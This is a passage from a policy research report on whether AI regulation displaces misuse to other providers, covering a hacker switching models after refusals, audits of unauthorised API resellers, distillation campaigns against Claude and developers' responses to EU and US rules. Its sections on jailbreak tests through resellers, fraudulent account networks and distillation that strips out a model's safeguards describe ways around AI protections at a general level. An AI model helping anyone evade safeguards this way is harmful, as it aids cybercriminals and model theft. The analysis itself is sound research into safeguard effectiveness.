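The displacement rate here was zero, but only because the safeguards had prevented nothing. As Bowers and Johnson insisted about policing, crime has to fall in the target area before any of it can be displaced. If the two developers had closed the hacker's accounts after the first flag, what the hacker did next would have been evidence about displacement. Uren believes the hacker could now do equally well with Qwen 3.6, a model that runs on a local machine. That is plausible for routine break-ins, given how far the capability lag has shrunk, but the files record only what the hacker did, so they can't confirm it.

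Uren concludes that keeping dangerous models away from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle" and that governments should concentrate on strengthening their defences. The case supports the advice about defences better than the claim that the battle is unwinnable. A stricter safeguard might well have stopped or delayed a beginner who needed a model to supply most of the skill and who lost nothing when its replies included objections.

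Cybercriminals do move when they lose other tools. In the same article, Uren reviews Operation Endgame, an international police campaign against the services that criminals use to spread and run malware. As the police shut down some of these services, customers moved to one called Rhadamanthys, until the police took it down in November 2025. Other services came back. Bumblebee, which installs malware on victims' computers, reappeared within five months of its disruption, SystemBC within three and DanaBot within six.

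However, the security company Proofpoint found that criminals who moved had to spend time rebuilding their methods around new tools, and that the takedowns spread distrust and made some sellers more careful about whom they dealt with. The analogy suggests that professional attackers would also leave a model that shut them out, after some delay and effort. An important difference is that police can go after a malware service again once it has rebuilt its servers, as they did with Bumblebee, but they can't take down copies of a model's weights.

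In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre described attackers using cheap open models and resold access to other models. Misusers displaced from a regulated model would use these options, but so would anyone who wanted to save money, including attackers who had never tried a closed model or been refused by one. To show that attackers switched, an investigator would need to follow the same attacker from a refusal or ban to the next model. The two options also have different implications for a rule, because a request through a reseller can still reach the regulated developer's own machines, where its filters can act on it.

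Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish reports on the misuse they detect, but a developer is badly placed to measure displacement because it sees only its own users. A banned user may give up, open a new account under another name, go to a competitor or download a model, and the developer can't tell someone who gave up from someone who downloaded a model.

Seized computers are a better source. The hacker's files let OALABS see two companies' models side by side, along with each refusal and what the hacker tried next. A few dozen such cases, collected before and after a developer tightened its safeguards, would tell us more about the displacement rate than any count of tokens. Careless attackers would be overrepresented, since they are the ones who leave their files behind. (This one had edited a CV on the machine used for the attacks.)

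### The "Open-Weight Paradox"

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) makes the fullest recent case that restrictions displace risk. Gomes argues that when governments restrict access to AI without offering a supervised alternative, demand moves from at least partly auditable services to smuggled chips, foreign providers and private machines. The paper, which was written before the June suspension, offers several indicators that this is already happening.

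The first indicator, chip smuggling, is also the best. The US Justice Department broke up a network that had used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's advanced chips between October 2024 and May 2025. The export controls clearly caused this, since a legal sale wouldn't require false papers. But calculating a displacement rate requires dividing by the value of all the chips that the controls kept out, which Gomes doesn't give. The smuggling also concerns hardware for building and running models, so it is weak evidence about whether misusers leave a developer that refuses them.

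Gomes also points to the growth of open-weight models. Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and free tools let people run compressed versions on ordinary computers. These figures don't separate people whom a restriction drove away from people who wanted a free, private or adaptable model, and most of the two million are probably harmless variations on earlier ones. Loan records let researchers compare shadow banking across counties where the rules had tightened by different amounts, but the open-weight figures allow no similar comparison.

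The last indicator is a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, conducted by the research firm Gartner between March and May 2025. It found that 69% of organisations suspected, or had evidence, that employees were using public AI tools against company rules. This is good evidence that some employees ignore their employers' bans. But the public tools may well include those of the big regulated developers. If so, the employees were moving towards companies with safety duties, which is the opposite of displacement to unregulated developers. The 69% is also a share of organisations, including those that only suspected a breach, so it could be just as high if only one employee in a hundred broke the rules.

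In the conclusion, Gomes adds "cross-border API substitution", in which users replace one country's AI service with another's. The paper has no data on this. Some came later from the June suspension, when the Chinese vendors' combined share on OpenRouter hardly changed.

Gomes's claim is more careful than the paper's subtitle, *Why Restricting Access to AI Models May Undermine the Safety It Seeks to Protect*. Gomes accepts that access limits, licensing and export controls can reduce real risks, especially for extreme capabilities, and argues only that displacement may offset the gain. This is the weak form of the objection, and it leaves open how large the offset is.

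## How do resale and distillation carry capability out of regulated labs?

Outside providers get some of their capability from regulated developers. Resellers buy access to a closed model and sell it to people its developer won't serve. In distillation, rival companies train their own models on a closed model's answers. If a competitor depends on a regulated developer, rules on the developer also affect what misusers find when they switch to the competitor. In the usual displacement argument, misusers switch to a competitor that is independent of the developer.

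### An audit of shadow APIs

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is the first systematic audit of shadow APIs, unauthorised resellers that hide where their answers come from. The researchers found 17 of these services in the code behind 187 academic papers. Unidentified individuals ran 15 of the 17, and only one had a valid company registration. Four had closed by the time the researchers finished writing.

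The researchers first searched papers accepted at two 2024 conferences, one on machine learning and one on language processing. Of the 2,113 papers with public code, 92 called a language model through an API, and 21 of those (23%) used at least one shadow API. The researchers then looked for other public code that used the same services, noted any new services in it, and repeated the search until they found nothing new.

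This method finds only resellers whose customers publish their code. Criminals don't, so it would miss a service that sells mainly to them. The figure of 187 papers is not a rate, because the search deliberately followed services it had already found. The 23% is closer to a rate, but it describes a small group of academics. The audit therefore shows that resale is common among researchers, but provides very little evidence about how many misusers buy access this way.

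Zhang and colleagues next checked whether buyers got the model they paid for. They tested eight models on each of three popular services, for a total of 24 endpoints (an endpoint is one model sold by one service). Their main tool sends a model a fixed set of questions and compares the replies with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 endpoints (45.83%) failed this identity check. In a trial on endpoints whose true model the researchers knew, the tool wrongly failed endpoints that served the advertised model 3% of the time, so false alarms should account for about one of the 11 failures at most.

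In four of the 11 failed checks, the replies matched a newer or larger model from the same developer, so a failed check doesn't always mean the buyer received something worse. Of the 18 endpoints sold as OpenAI or Google models, 15 matched a model from the right company and three matched small open-weight models from China. Most of these requests were therefore probably still reaching a regulated developer's model, though a match doesn't prove which model replied.

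A resold model could perform worse than the official version even when its fingerprint matched. The fingerprint of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash matched at all three resellers, but the model scored about 37% on a medical exam through them, compared with 84% through the official API. Zhang and colleagues suspect the resellers cut the model's reasoning time to save money.

Models accessed through resellers gave more harmful replies than the official versions in some tests and less harmful replies in others. The researchers sent harmful requests, disguised with known jailbreak techniques, to three of the models and scored the replies from 0 (harmless) to 1. With one technique, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini scored 0.04 through a reseller and 0.02 officially. With another, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 0.67 through resellers and 0.90 officially. GPT-5-mini's score doubled but stayed close to zero, and in most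 cases with larger gaps, the resellers' replies were less harmful. Weaker answers may explain some of that, since a muddled reply does less harm. On this evidence, buying from a general-purpose reseller is not a reliable way to escape a model's safeguards, though a service that advertised to criminals could behave quite differently.

### Why bans and prices create resellers

OpenAI does not offer its API in China, Russia or Iran, and Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. These restrictions leave people who would pay for the models with no official seller. Most authors in the audit worked in places with such restrictions. Other buyers can't use the accepted payment methods, or are students or small laboratories that find the official price too high.

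The audited prices suggest that access matters more than discounts to some buyers. One service charged about seven times the official price for a Google model. Another charged 9% more than the official price for GPT-4o-mini, but its replies matched those of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that anyone can download. Buyers struggle to notice such a swap because the two models score almost the same on a standard science test, though on hard mathematics the official GPT-4o-mini scored 14% and Qwen 3%. Price did not predict how closely an endpoint matched the official model.

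Misusers face the same risk of fraud. A misuser who pays for a leading model but receives a small one can do less damage, which lowers the relative harm of the displaced use.

None of the four laws described at the start of this report can have created this market. The audit's first papers date from 2024, before the EU's duties for general-purpose models began and before any of the three states had passed its law. The resellers are good evidence that some demand survives regional bans, but a transparency report or an incident notice does not stop anyone from buying access. Even for the bans, a displacement rate cannot be calculated from the audit, because nobody has counted the people who gave up on getting access.

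### What the developer sees behind a reseller

If a reseller passes requests on to the real model, the developer still receives their text. The developer's filters can block a dangerous request, and the refusals trained into the model still work. The developer also sees the account, payment method and timing, but not who wrote the request. It may therefore be unable to tell that 50 questions on one account came from 50 people, or that one person asked 50 questions through 50 accounts.

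Resellers weaken safeguards that depend on a user's history. A developer is less likely to notice a worrying pattern of questions if a reseller has scattered them across accounts, and closing one account does little to stop the person using it. Misuse through a reseller is probably more harmful than misuse through direct access, but less harmful than misuse of a downloaded model. If the reseller has secretly substituted another model, the original developer sees none of the user's questions.

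Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that one reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed requests from AI companies with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned accounts, the network replaced them with new ones.

In June, Anthropic accused the Chinese technology company Alibaba of an even larger campaign. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that the campaign involved more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a busy but ordinary customer might send. These totals cover fraudulently opened accounts but not accounts stolen from real customers, which would be harder to spot because they have a history of legitimate use.

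Anthropic eventually traced several campaigns to specific AI companies, and in one case to individual researchers. It looked for many accounts that shared payment methods, coordinated their activity and sent variations of the same request tens of thousands of times. A lone fraudster sends too few requests to be detected this way, so these cases don't show that a developer could find one person misusing a model among a reseller's customers.

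### How distillation works

Training adjusts a language model's weights to make the text in its training data more probable. In distillation, a stronger "teacher" model writes part of that text, and the "student" model learns to answer as the teacher would. Developers routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper versions.

Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a simple example from Shanghai Jiao Tong University in 2024. Researchers there selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages. They then trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further on those examples. They had to query o1 only once for each answer and could reuse the data as often as they liked.

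The teacher model can also help train the student model without supplying answers, either by writing practice problems or by grading the student's attempts so that training reinforces those that score well. Anthropic believes that the Chinese company DeepSeek used Claude as a grader.

Distillers most want the teacher model's reasoning, the working it writes before its final answer, because it shows a student model how to solve a hard problem. According to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's findings, the company measured the benefit on a test of fixing real software. A student trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4%, while one trained on summaries of that reasoning scored 71.8%.

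The student model copies the teacher's behaviour only in the areas that its training data covers, and it still needs a lot of computing power. It does not inherit the safeguards that the teacher's developer runs separately. It might pick up some refusals from the data, but a company collecting useful answers has good reason to discard them. Distillation can therefore move a capability from a model with several layers of protection to one with few or none.

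### What the labs and the US agencies report

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures.

| Company accused | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts | Became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | About 24,000 with Moonshot and MiniMax | February 2026 |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | See DeepSeek | February 2026 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | See DeepSeek | February 2026 |
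| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 | June 2026 |

MiniMax was still collecting data when Anthropic detected it. MiniMax moved nearly half of its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that by September, Anthropic said it had disrupted campaigns by seven Chinese labs.

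Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and supports export controls on chips to China, so it has an interest in making the accusation. But other American companies report similar activity. Just Security notes that Google found attempts to extract Gemini's capabilities, and that Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek take large amounts of data through OpenAI's API in 2024.

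The US government made its most detailed accusation on 8 September 2026, when the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since late 2024, partly through a grey market of resellers. They called distillation the core of these companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement", and said the Chinese government was probably aware of it. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) points out that being aware of a campaign is different from directing it.

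The advisory names the models each company used, but some of the details conflict. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. R1 first came out in January 2025, and GPT-5 came out in August 2025. DeepSeek later updated both R1 and V3, which might explain the mention of GPT-5 but not the dates. This possible error doesn't refute the main accusation, but it suggests treating the model lists with some caution.

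### How much of China's progress does distillation explain?

Chinese officials have denied allegations of distillation while also defending the practice, an awkward combination. In a statement about Moonshot's Kimi K3, summarised in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, the commerce ministry flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, but also argued that distillation is widespread in both countries. In private talks in July, according to Reuters, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no firm commitment.

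Distillation is standard and not illegal in itself, so the dispute is about permission. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competitors, and Anthropic does not sell to Chinese companies. Hsiao (2026) observes in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that American developers also build products on Chinese open models. But the Chinese companies published those weights for others to use, so the two practices are hardly equivalent.

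People who accept that distillation happened disagree about how much it helped Chinese developers. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Anthropic takes a position somewhere between the two, saying that recent Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on American models.

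Neither side has published a measurement of how much capability comes from distillation. The NSA, CISA and FBI infer that distillation is central from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but the amount of data a company collects does not show how much its model improved. DeepSeek accounts for less than 1% of the exchanges in Anthropic's February figures, and people on the Shanghai project thought 5,000 answers were worth collecting. Measuring the effect would require training the same student model with and without the teacher's data. Anthropic's experiment comes closest, but it compares full reasoning with summaries, so it cannot show how a student would do with no teacher.

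Anthropic's new defences may provide a better test of whether distillation is the main reason that Chinese models keep up. If it is, their capability lag should lengthen once extraction becomes harder. The lag had not obviously lengthened by early December. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, about two months after the closed model it matched on a general index. But that was only three weeks after Anthropic announced the defences, and Moonshot had probably collected most of its training data before then. Models that begin training in 2027 will be more informative.

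### Did safeguards hold back Kimi K3?

In the summer of 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 did well on general benchmarks but far worse than the leading American models in a test of exploit-writing. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the contrast. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so if Moonshot trained K3 largely on Claude's answers, those answers would have covered programming and general knowledge well but exploits poorly. The American models scored much higher partly because the testers had switched off safeguards that a distiller would have faced.

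If this is right, safeguards that protect against misuse by users also keep dangerous skills out of models that other companies train on the outputs. The agencies' advisory is consistent with this, since the skills they accuse Moonshot of distilling include software engineering and mathematics but not hacking.

Timing is a simpler explanation, though. American models' hacking ability jumped sharply in April 2026, only three months before K3's release. Open-weight models were four to seven months behind on hacking, so K3 would probably have missed the jump however Moonshot had trained it. Claude Fable 5, the model that US officials most often mention in connection with K3, had been publicly available for less than three weeks in total before K3 came out. If K3's training was nearly complete by the time Fable became available, Fable's answers could have influenced only the last stages.

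Another Chinese company seems to have got past the obstacle. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says that Zhipu, which owns the Z.ai brand, distilled the hacking abilities of leading American models while developing a new one. A Chinese news report, *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%* (杨, 2026), identifies the new model as GLM-5.3. An independent estimate still put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on hacking, so Zhipu may have extracted only part of what it wanted, but filters evidently did not make the skill unavailable.

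Results from Moonshot's next model, K3.1 Pro, do not settle the question either. It matched Anthropic's Mythos 5 at breaking into simulated networks, which is hard to explain if K3 was limited mainly by a lack of hacking answers from Claude. However, K3's clearest weakness was in writing exploits, which the network test did not measure directly. The Decoder's explanation may account for some of K3's weakness, but the ordinary delay between closed and open models would be enough to explain it even if safeguards had no effect.

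### When outside supply depends on regulated labs

Some outside AI providers obtain capability from regulated developers by reselling access or distilling outputs. Economists who study carbon leakage can usually assume that foreign factories don't depend on regulated ones to produce, but this *derived supply* does depend on regulated developers. A rule that makes those developers guard their accounts and outputs better can therefore shrink it.

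To defend against distillation, Anthropic restricted access to Claude's reasoning, added filters that detect attempts to extract it, and banned tens of thousands of accounts. Anthropic estimates from early evidence that the amount of data distillers collect has fallen by about 90–99%, but this estimate would not include distillers the company failed to detect.

Reducing the data also does not reduce what the student learns by the same proportion. The student trained on summaries still scored 71.8%, 8.6 percentage points below the one trained on the full reasoning. A tenth of the exchanges in the Alibaba campaign would still be almost 2.9 million. Restricting access to reasoning probably does more to slow distillers and raise their costs than to limit what they can eventually achieve.

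Still, even a modest effect could matter in the break-even test, because weaker outside models reduce the harm from everyone who misuses them. In the earlier bad case, a rule stops 100 misuses, 60 of them reappear with a relative harm of 1.8, and total harm rises by 8 units. Suppose outside providers also serve 200 misusers who never used a regulated model, each causing the same 1.8 units of harm. If better protection of outputs makes every outside misuse 10% less harmful, the 60 displaced misuses cause about 97 units of harm instead of 108, and the other 200 cause 36 units less than before. The rule now cuts total harm by about 39 units. In this invented example, most of the gain comes from people the rule never displaced.

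Developers have limited reason to block distillers voluntarily. Distillers pay for their tokens, and 许 reports that Anthropic gave up meaningful revenue, on trillions of tokens, by turning them away. The company bears the lost revenue, while much of the benefit goes to the public. In *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, Zhou (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that patchy defences would push distillers to less protected services. That would be displacement among the large American developers themselves, which one company's precautions can't prevent but a common duty could.

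Other restrictions can increase derived supply. A regional ban sends ordinary researchers to resellers, and their payments help keep the resellers in business. It also lets distillers hide their requests among those from researchers, as in the network that mixed the two. A developer that blocks a whole country may therefore find it harder to see who is copying its model.

Duties on closed models also can't stop developers from distilling models whose weights are public. The advisory's list of models that Moonshot distilled includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published. Anyone can run that model privately and collect as many answers as they like, with no account for OpenAI to ban. Chinese models that are already public will also stay public, and developers can use their answers to train new models.

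Regulated developers' ability to reduce outside supply thus depends on what is driving Chinese progress, which is disputed. If Washington is right that distillation is the main reason, then much of the outside supply is derived from American models, and rules on a few American companies influence foreign models more than critics of those rules usually acknowledge. If engineering and original research matter more, the same rules would slow foreign models only a little.

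## Do developers relocate, withhold models or stay below the thresholds?

A regulated developer can also avoid the rules by moving abroad, keeping a product out of a market, staying below a threshold, or publishing a model's weights to qualify for an exemption. Any of these could change what is available to misusers, even if no customer looks for an alternative.

### Moving abroad

The AI Act and the three American state laws also apply to developers based elsewhere, so a developer can't escape them just by moving, the way a factory can escape a carbon price. A Paris developer that moved to Dubai would have the same EU duties unless it also stopped serving European customers.

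Good evidence of relocation would be a developer that moved after a rule took effect, stopped serving the regulated market, and kept building models the rule would have covered. A new overseas office or data centre is not enough, since companies also go abroad for cheap electricity, chips and staff.

Indirect evidence from Europe suggests that developers are staying. The European companies Mistral, Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs have signed the EU's Code of Practice, which a company planning to leave the European market would have little reason to do.

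Many of the developers outside the rules were never under them to begin with. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, seven months before the EU's duties for general-purpose models began. *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, reports that authorities in 13 jurisdictions opened investigations and that Italy banned the DeepSeek app within 72 hours, but that anyone could still download the weights. This failure of enforcement limits what the rule achieves, but it isn't displacement, because DeepSeek would have published the same weights without the AI Act. Models like R1 do make displacement more harmful, because they give users who leave a regulated developer a better alternative.

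### Who signed the Code of Practice

The voluntary Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba are not on the list, though the Commission warns that new signatures may take time to appear.

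Companies that refuse to sign the EU code of practice, as Meta did, must still comply with the law and show in some other way that they do. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The European Commission says it will focus on whether signatories keep to the Code. Meta gave up those advantages, yet it launched its Muse agent across the EU in December 2026, four months after the Commission gained the power to fine the company.

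### Withheld and delayed products

If a law keeps products out of a market, delays should appear there but not in a similar market without the law, and they should begin or grow after the law's duties take effect. The United Kingdom is a useful comparison for the EU because it has very similar data protection law but no AI Act.

The best data come from GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, which covers 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the UK, compared with the United States. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK. GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases across both markets mainly to regulation. Nine others had a different main cause, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an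 unfinished product.

The regulation responsible was mostly data protection law, especially its limits on training with personal data. Models that handle images, audio or live video were delayed or withheld more often than text models. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed or blocked any models. In the first five months of 2026, when the Act's duties already applied, the four companies did not delay or withhold any publicly released model in either market.

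That result is encouraging for the Act, but it is early. The data cover ten months in which the duties applied and none of the period since August 2026, when fines became possible. Figueiredo (2026) reports that the researchers warned that enforcement could create barriers later. The researchers also drew the causes from public sources, including companies' own explanations, and a company that dislikes a law has a reason to blame it. Davies (2024) cites experts who thought that withholding products might be a way to pressure EU policymakers.

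Products that reached Europe late, or not at all, show how much the UK comparison helps:

| Product | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's multimodal Llama (2024) | Withheld | Release planned |
| OpenAI's Operator agent (2025) | 13 March | By 21 February |
| OpenAI's Dots agents, Pro plan (2026) | 64 days after launch | 64 days after launch |
| Meta's Muse agent (2026) | 90 days after US launch | About 76 days after US launch |

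Meta withheld its multimodal Llama model from the EU, blaming "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment", according to Silicon UK's *Meta Refuses EU Release Of Multimodal Llama AI Model*. ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe* notes that Meta still planned to release the model in Britain, which has similar data protection rules. In 2025, The Decoder's *Meta releases first multimodal Llama-4 models, leaves EU out in the cold* reported that Meta had also barred people and companies in the EU from using Llama 4. This kind of ban mainly affects those who respect it, such as European companies with lawyers, because a misuser can still find a copy of the weights.

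Both Llama decisions and the Operator delay, described in The Decoder's *OpenAI launches in Europe and more countries* (2025), predate the AI Act's duties for these models. The two agents from 2026 are better tests. Le Recul's *OpenAI lance les dots, des agents qui travaillent sans vous* (2026) reports that when OpenAI launched Dots on 29 September, it left out Pro subscribers in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland, but gave Business Premium customers access everywhere. It opened Dots to the three regions on 2 December, according to らぼまる's *Dots、ChatGPT Plusで世界中で利用可能に EEA・UK・スイスにも* (2026). The AI Act's duties on models are an unlikely cause, because the Act is not British or Swiss law and selling the same service to European businesses would have triggered those duties anyway. Rules that protect consumers or their data would fit the pattern better, as would an ordinary staged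 launch.

*Meta Launches Its Muse AI Agent Across the EU* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Muse launched in the US on 8 September and in the EU on 7 December, two weeks after its UK launch. The UK therefore waited about 76 days and the EU 90, so at most two weeks of the EU's delay could come from something specific to the EU. Meta may simply have launched in one market at a time.

American decisions now keep some of the strongest models out of Europe. Digital Journal's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited the release of a new model to the United States in the same month as the order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. CEPS reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency spent weeks asking Anthropic for access to Mythos. GovAI concludes that US national security concerns may now be a bigger barrier for Europeans than regulation.

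State laws give developers even less reason to withhold products. SB 53 applies to a company based on the models it has trained and the revenue it has earned, so a company that refused Californian customers would still have to comply.

### Staying below a threshold

A developer that wants to avoid the heaviest duties could stop training a model just short of 10^25 or 10^26 operations. Tax economists look for a similar response by checking whether unusually many people report incomes just under the point where a higher rate begins. For AI, the equivalent evidence would be a cluster of models just below a threshold, few just above it, and no such cluster before the law.

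A single model below the threshold does little to show that its developer is avoiding regulation, since reasoning models can be capable without a very large training run. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) suggests that many more companies could build leading models if large training runs mattered less. A company might therefore stay under the threshold because a smaller training run is the cheapest way to get the model it wants.

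Outsiders would also struggle to spot a cluster of models just below the threshold. If their estimates of training compute are off by a factor of two, they can't tell a model at 90% of the threshold from one at 110%. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament complain that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims, including those about compute. Until regulators can do that, a lack of visible avoidance is weak evidence that nobody is avoiding the rules.

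Moving the AI business into a subsidiary doesn't bring a company below California's revenue threshold, because the test counts affiliates' revenue together. The European Commission can also designate models below the EU's threshold for the same duties as those above it. Building on another company's published weights is an easier way to avoid the duties. But it is also much cheaper than training a model from scratch, so most companies that do it probably aren't trying to avoid regulation.

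### Opening a model to use an exemption

The EU's open-source exemption could also influence what developers release. Strong evidence would be a company that had planned a closed model, switched to an open-source one after the exemption took effect, and kept it free and below the systemic-risk tier to qualify.

The closest American case is Meta's plan to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, which would apparently take the model out of the federal safety review. But Meta published the weights of its Llama models long before that review existed, so the plan alone is weak evidence that Meta is trying to avoid it.

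Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, work out when such an exemption should matter. In their setup, a *generalist* has built a general-purpose model with performance α₀ and chooses how open to make it. A *specialist* then fine-tunes it for a particular use, raising its performance to α₁. The two bargain over how to share the revenue.

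Openness, ω, runs from 0 to 1. At 1 everything is public, and at 0 the generalist releases nothing. Values just above 0 stand for a fully closed product. Before the game starts, a regulator sets a threshold θ, the openness a model needs to count as open source, and a penalty p, the cost of complying with the rules that a less open model must follow. The generalist's payoff is:

(εω + δ(1 − ω))α₁ − α₀ω − c(1 − ω)α₁ − p (the last term only if ω < θ)

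Here δ is the generalist's share of the revenue from a closed model, ε is the value of a good reputation from an open one, and c is the cost of hosting. Opening the model costs α₀ω in documentation and safety work and reduces licence income, but users take over some of the hosting. It also makes fine-tuning cheaper. The specialist's best choice is:

α₁ = α₀ + ω(1 − δ(1 − ω) − cω)/2

So the specialist improves a nearly closed model very little. With α₁ and δ held fixed, the generalist does equally well by staying closed and by opening just enough to qualify when:

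p = θ(α₀ + (δ − ε − c)α₁)

The right-hand side is what the generalist loses by opening the model to the threshold. If the penalty is lower than this loss, the generalist keeps the model closed and pays the penalty. If the penalty is higher, it opens the model, provided that releasing it is still worthwhile.

In an invented example, α₀ and α₁ are both 1, δ is 0.5, ε is 0.1 and c is 0.01. Holding α₁ at 1 ignores the specialist's improvements.

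| Threshold θ | Penalty p | Payoff if closed | Payoff if just open enough | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.39 | 0.21 | Stays closed |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.19 | 0.21 | Opens |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.19 | −0.34 | Stays closed |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.11 | −0.34 | No release |

A demanding definition of open source can therefore backfire. When the threshold for counting as open source is 0.2, a penalty of 0.3 leads the developer to open the model. When the threshold is 0.6, the developer pays the same penalty and changes nothing, and doubling the penalty leads it to keep the model off the market.

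In the full model, the outcome depends heavily on the AI model's starting performance. A developer with a weak AI model needs the specialist's improvements, so a well-chosen rule can leave both better off. A developer with a strong one can sell it without help and tends to keep it closed even when unregulated. A rule can still push it to open the model, but mainly by shifting money to the specialist.

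These results assume that the generalist has no competitors and can't move abroad. Qiu and colleagues also represent openness as a single number and treat more of it as generally good, so their model doesn't count harm from misuse. Most importantly for the AI Act, they assume that a developer avoids the penalty by opening its model. Under the Act, that is true only in the lower tier, where few companies would give away a valuable model to save a little paperwork. Open models above the systemic-risk threshold get no exemption. If the duties cost the same for open and closed models, p is subtracted from both payoffs and cannot affect the choice between them, though it could still make release unprofitable.

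### The "regulatory cliff"

Critics argue that the duties burden open developers more than closed ones. *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, says that exemptions for cheap or low-compute models create a "regulatory cliff" near the frontier. Developers of small open models have few duties, but once a model crosses the threshold, its developer may face uncertain liability for what other people do with it, with no clear way to comply. Closed developers face less risk when they cross because they can monitor their users and cut them off. Developers who want to publish weights therefore have a reason to stop short of the frontier.

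This jump in duties is clearest in the EU. When an open model crosses the systemic-risk threshold, its provider loses an exemption from the lower tier's documentation requirements and must also mitigate risks in a model it can't recall. The provider of a closed model already had to meet those requirements, so its duties grow by less.

The commentary's main examples are OpenAI, which published the weights of a model weaker than its own GPT-5, and Meta, which delayed its largest open model. Both companies cited safety, but the commentary acknowledges that they also had commercial reasons. Qiu and colleagues' model predicts the same pattern even without regulation, because a company earns more by selling its best model than by giving it away. The examples therefore can't show how much the cliff matters.

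The usual reply is that compliance is a fixed cost, and a small one for any company that can afford to train a frontier model. If staff, reports and audits cost $10 million a year, an invented figure, that would be 2% of revenue for a company at the $500 million line in the state laws and 0.1% for one with $10 billion. Some of the cost is not new, since the major developers already had safety frameworks. The reply is weaker in Europe, where the upper tier has no revenue test, so a small company with one very large model could have to meet every requirement.

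But the commentary would accept a requirement that frontier developers get outside evaluations, share the findings with government and document their decision to release, and it calls such duties "relatively straightforward". California, New York and Illinois later passed laws with similar requirements. The commentary's main objection is to licensing and to liability for misuse by strangers, which those three laws do not impose. Such liability would grow with the number of people who download a model and the damage they do, so comparing fixed costs with a training budget would no longer answer the argument.

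## Does the campaign finance record predict what AI rules will do?

Issacharoff and Karlan's argument that political money always finds a way around limits depends on four conditions. People must still want what the rule restricts, they must have a close substitute, and the law must be unable to stop them from using it. For the shift in money to do harm, the new recipients must also be less accountable than the old ones. AI meets some of these conditions better than others, and whether it meets a given condition often depends on the kind of rule.

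### Who still wants what the rule restricts?

Political donors keep looking for ways to spend because they care who wins. Likewise, a ransomware gang has a lasting motive, expects a large return, and will try another model if the first one refuses to help.

A contribution limit stops every large donor from giving as much as they want. But most people who use AI have no harmful aim, so a safeguard against malicious code still lets an office worker use the model for almost everything it could do before.

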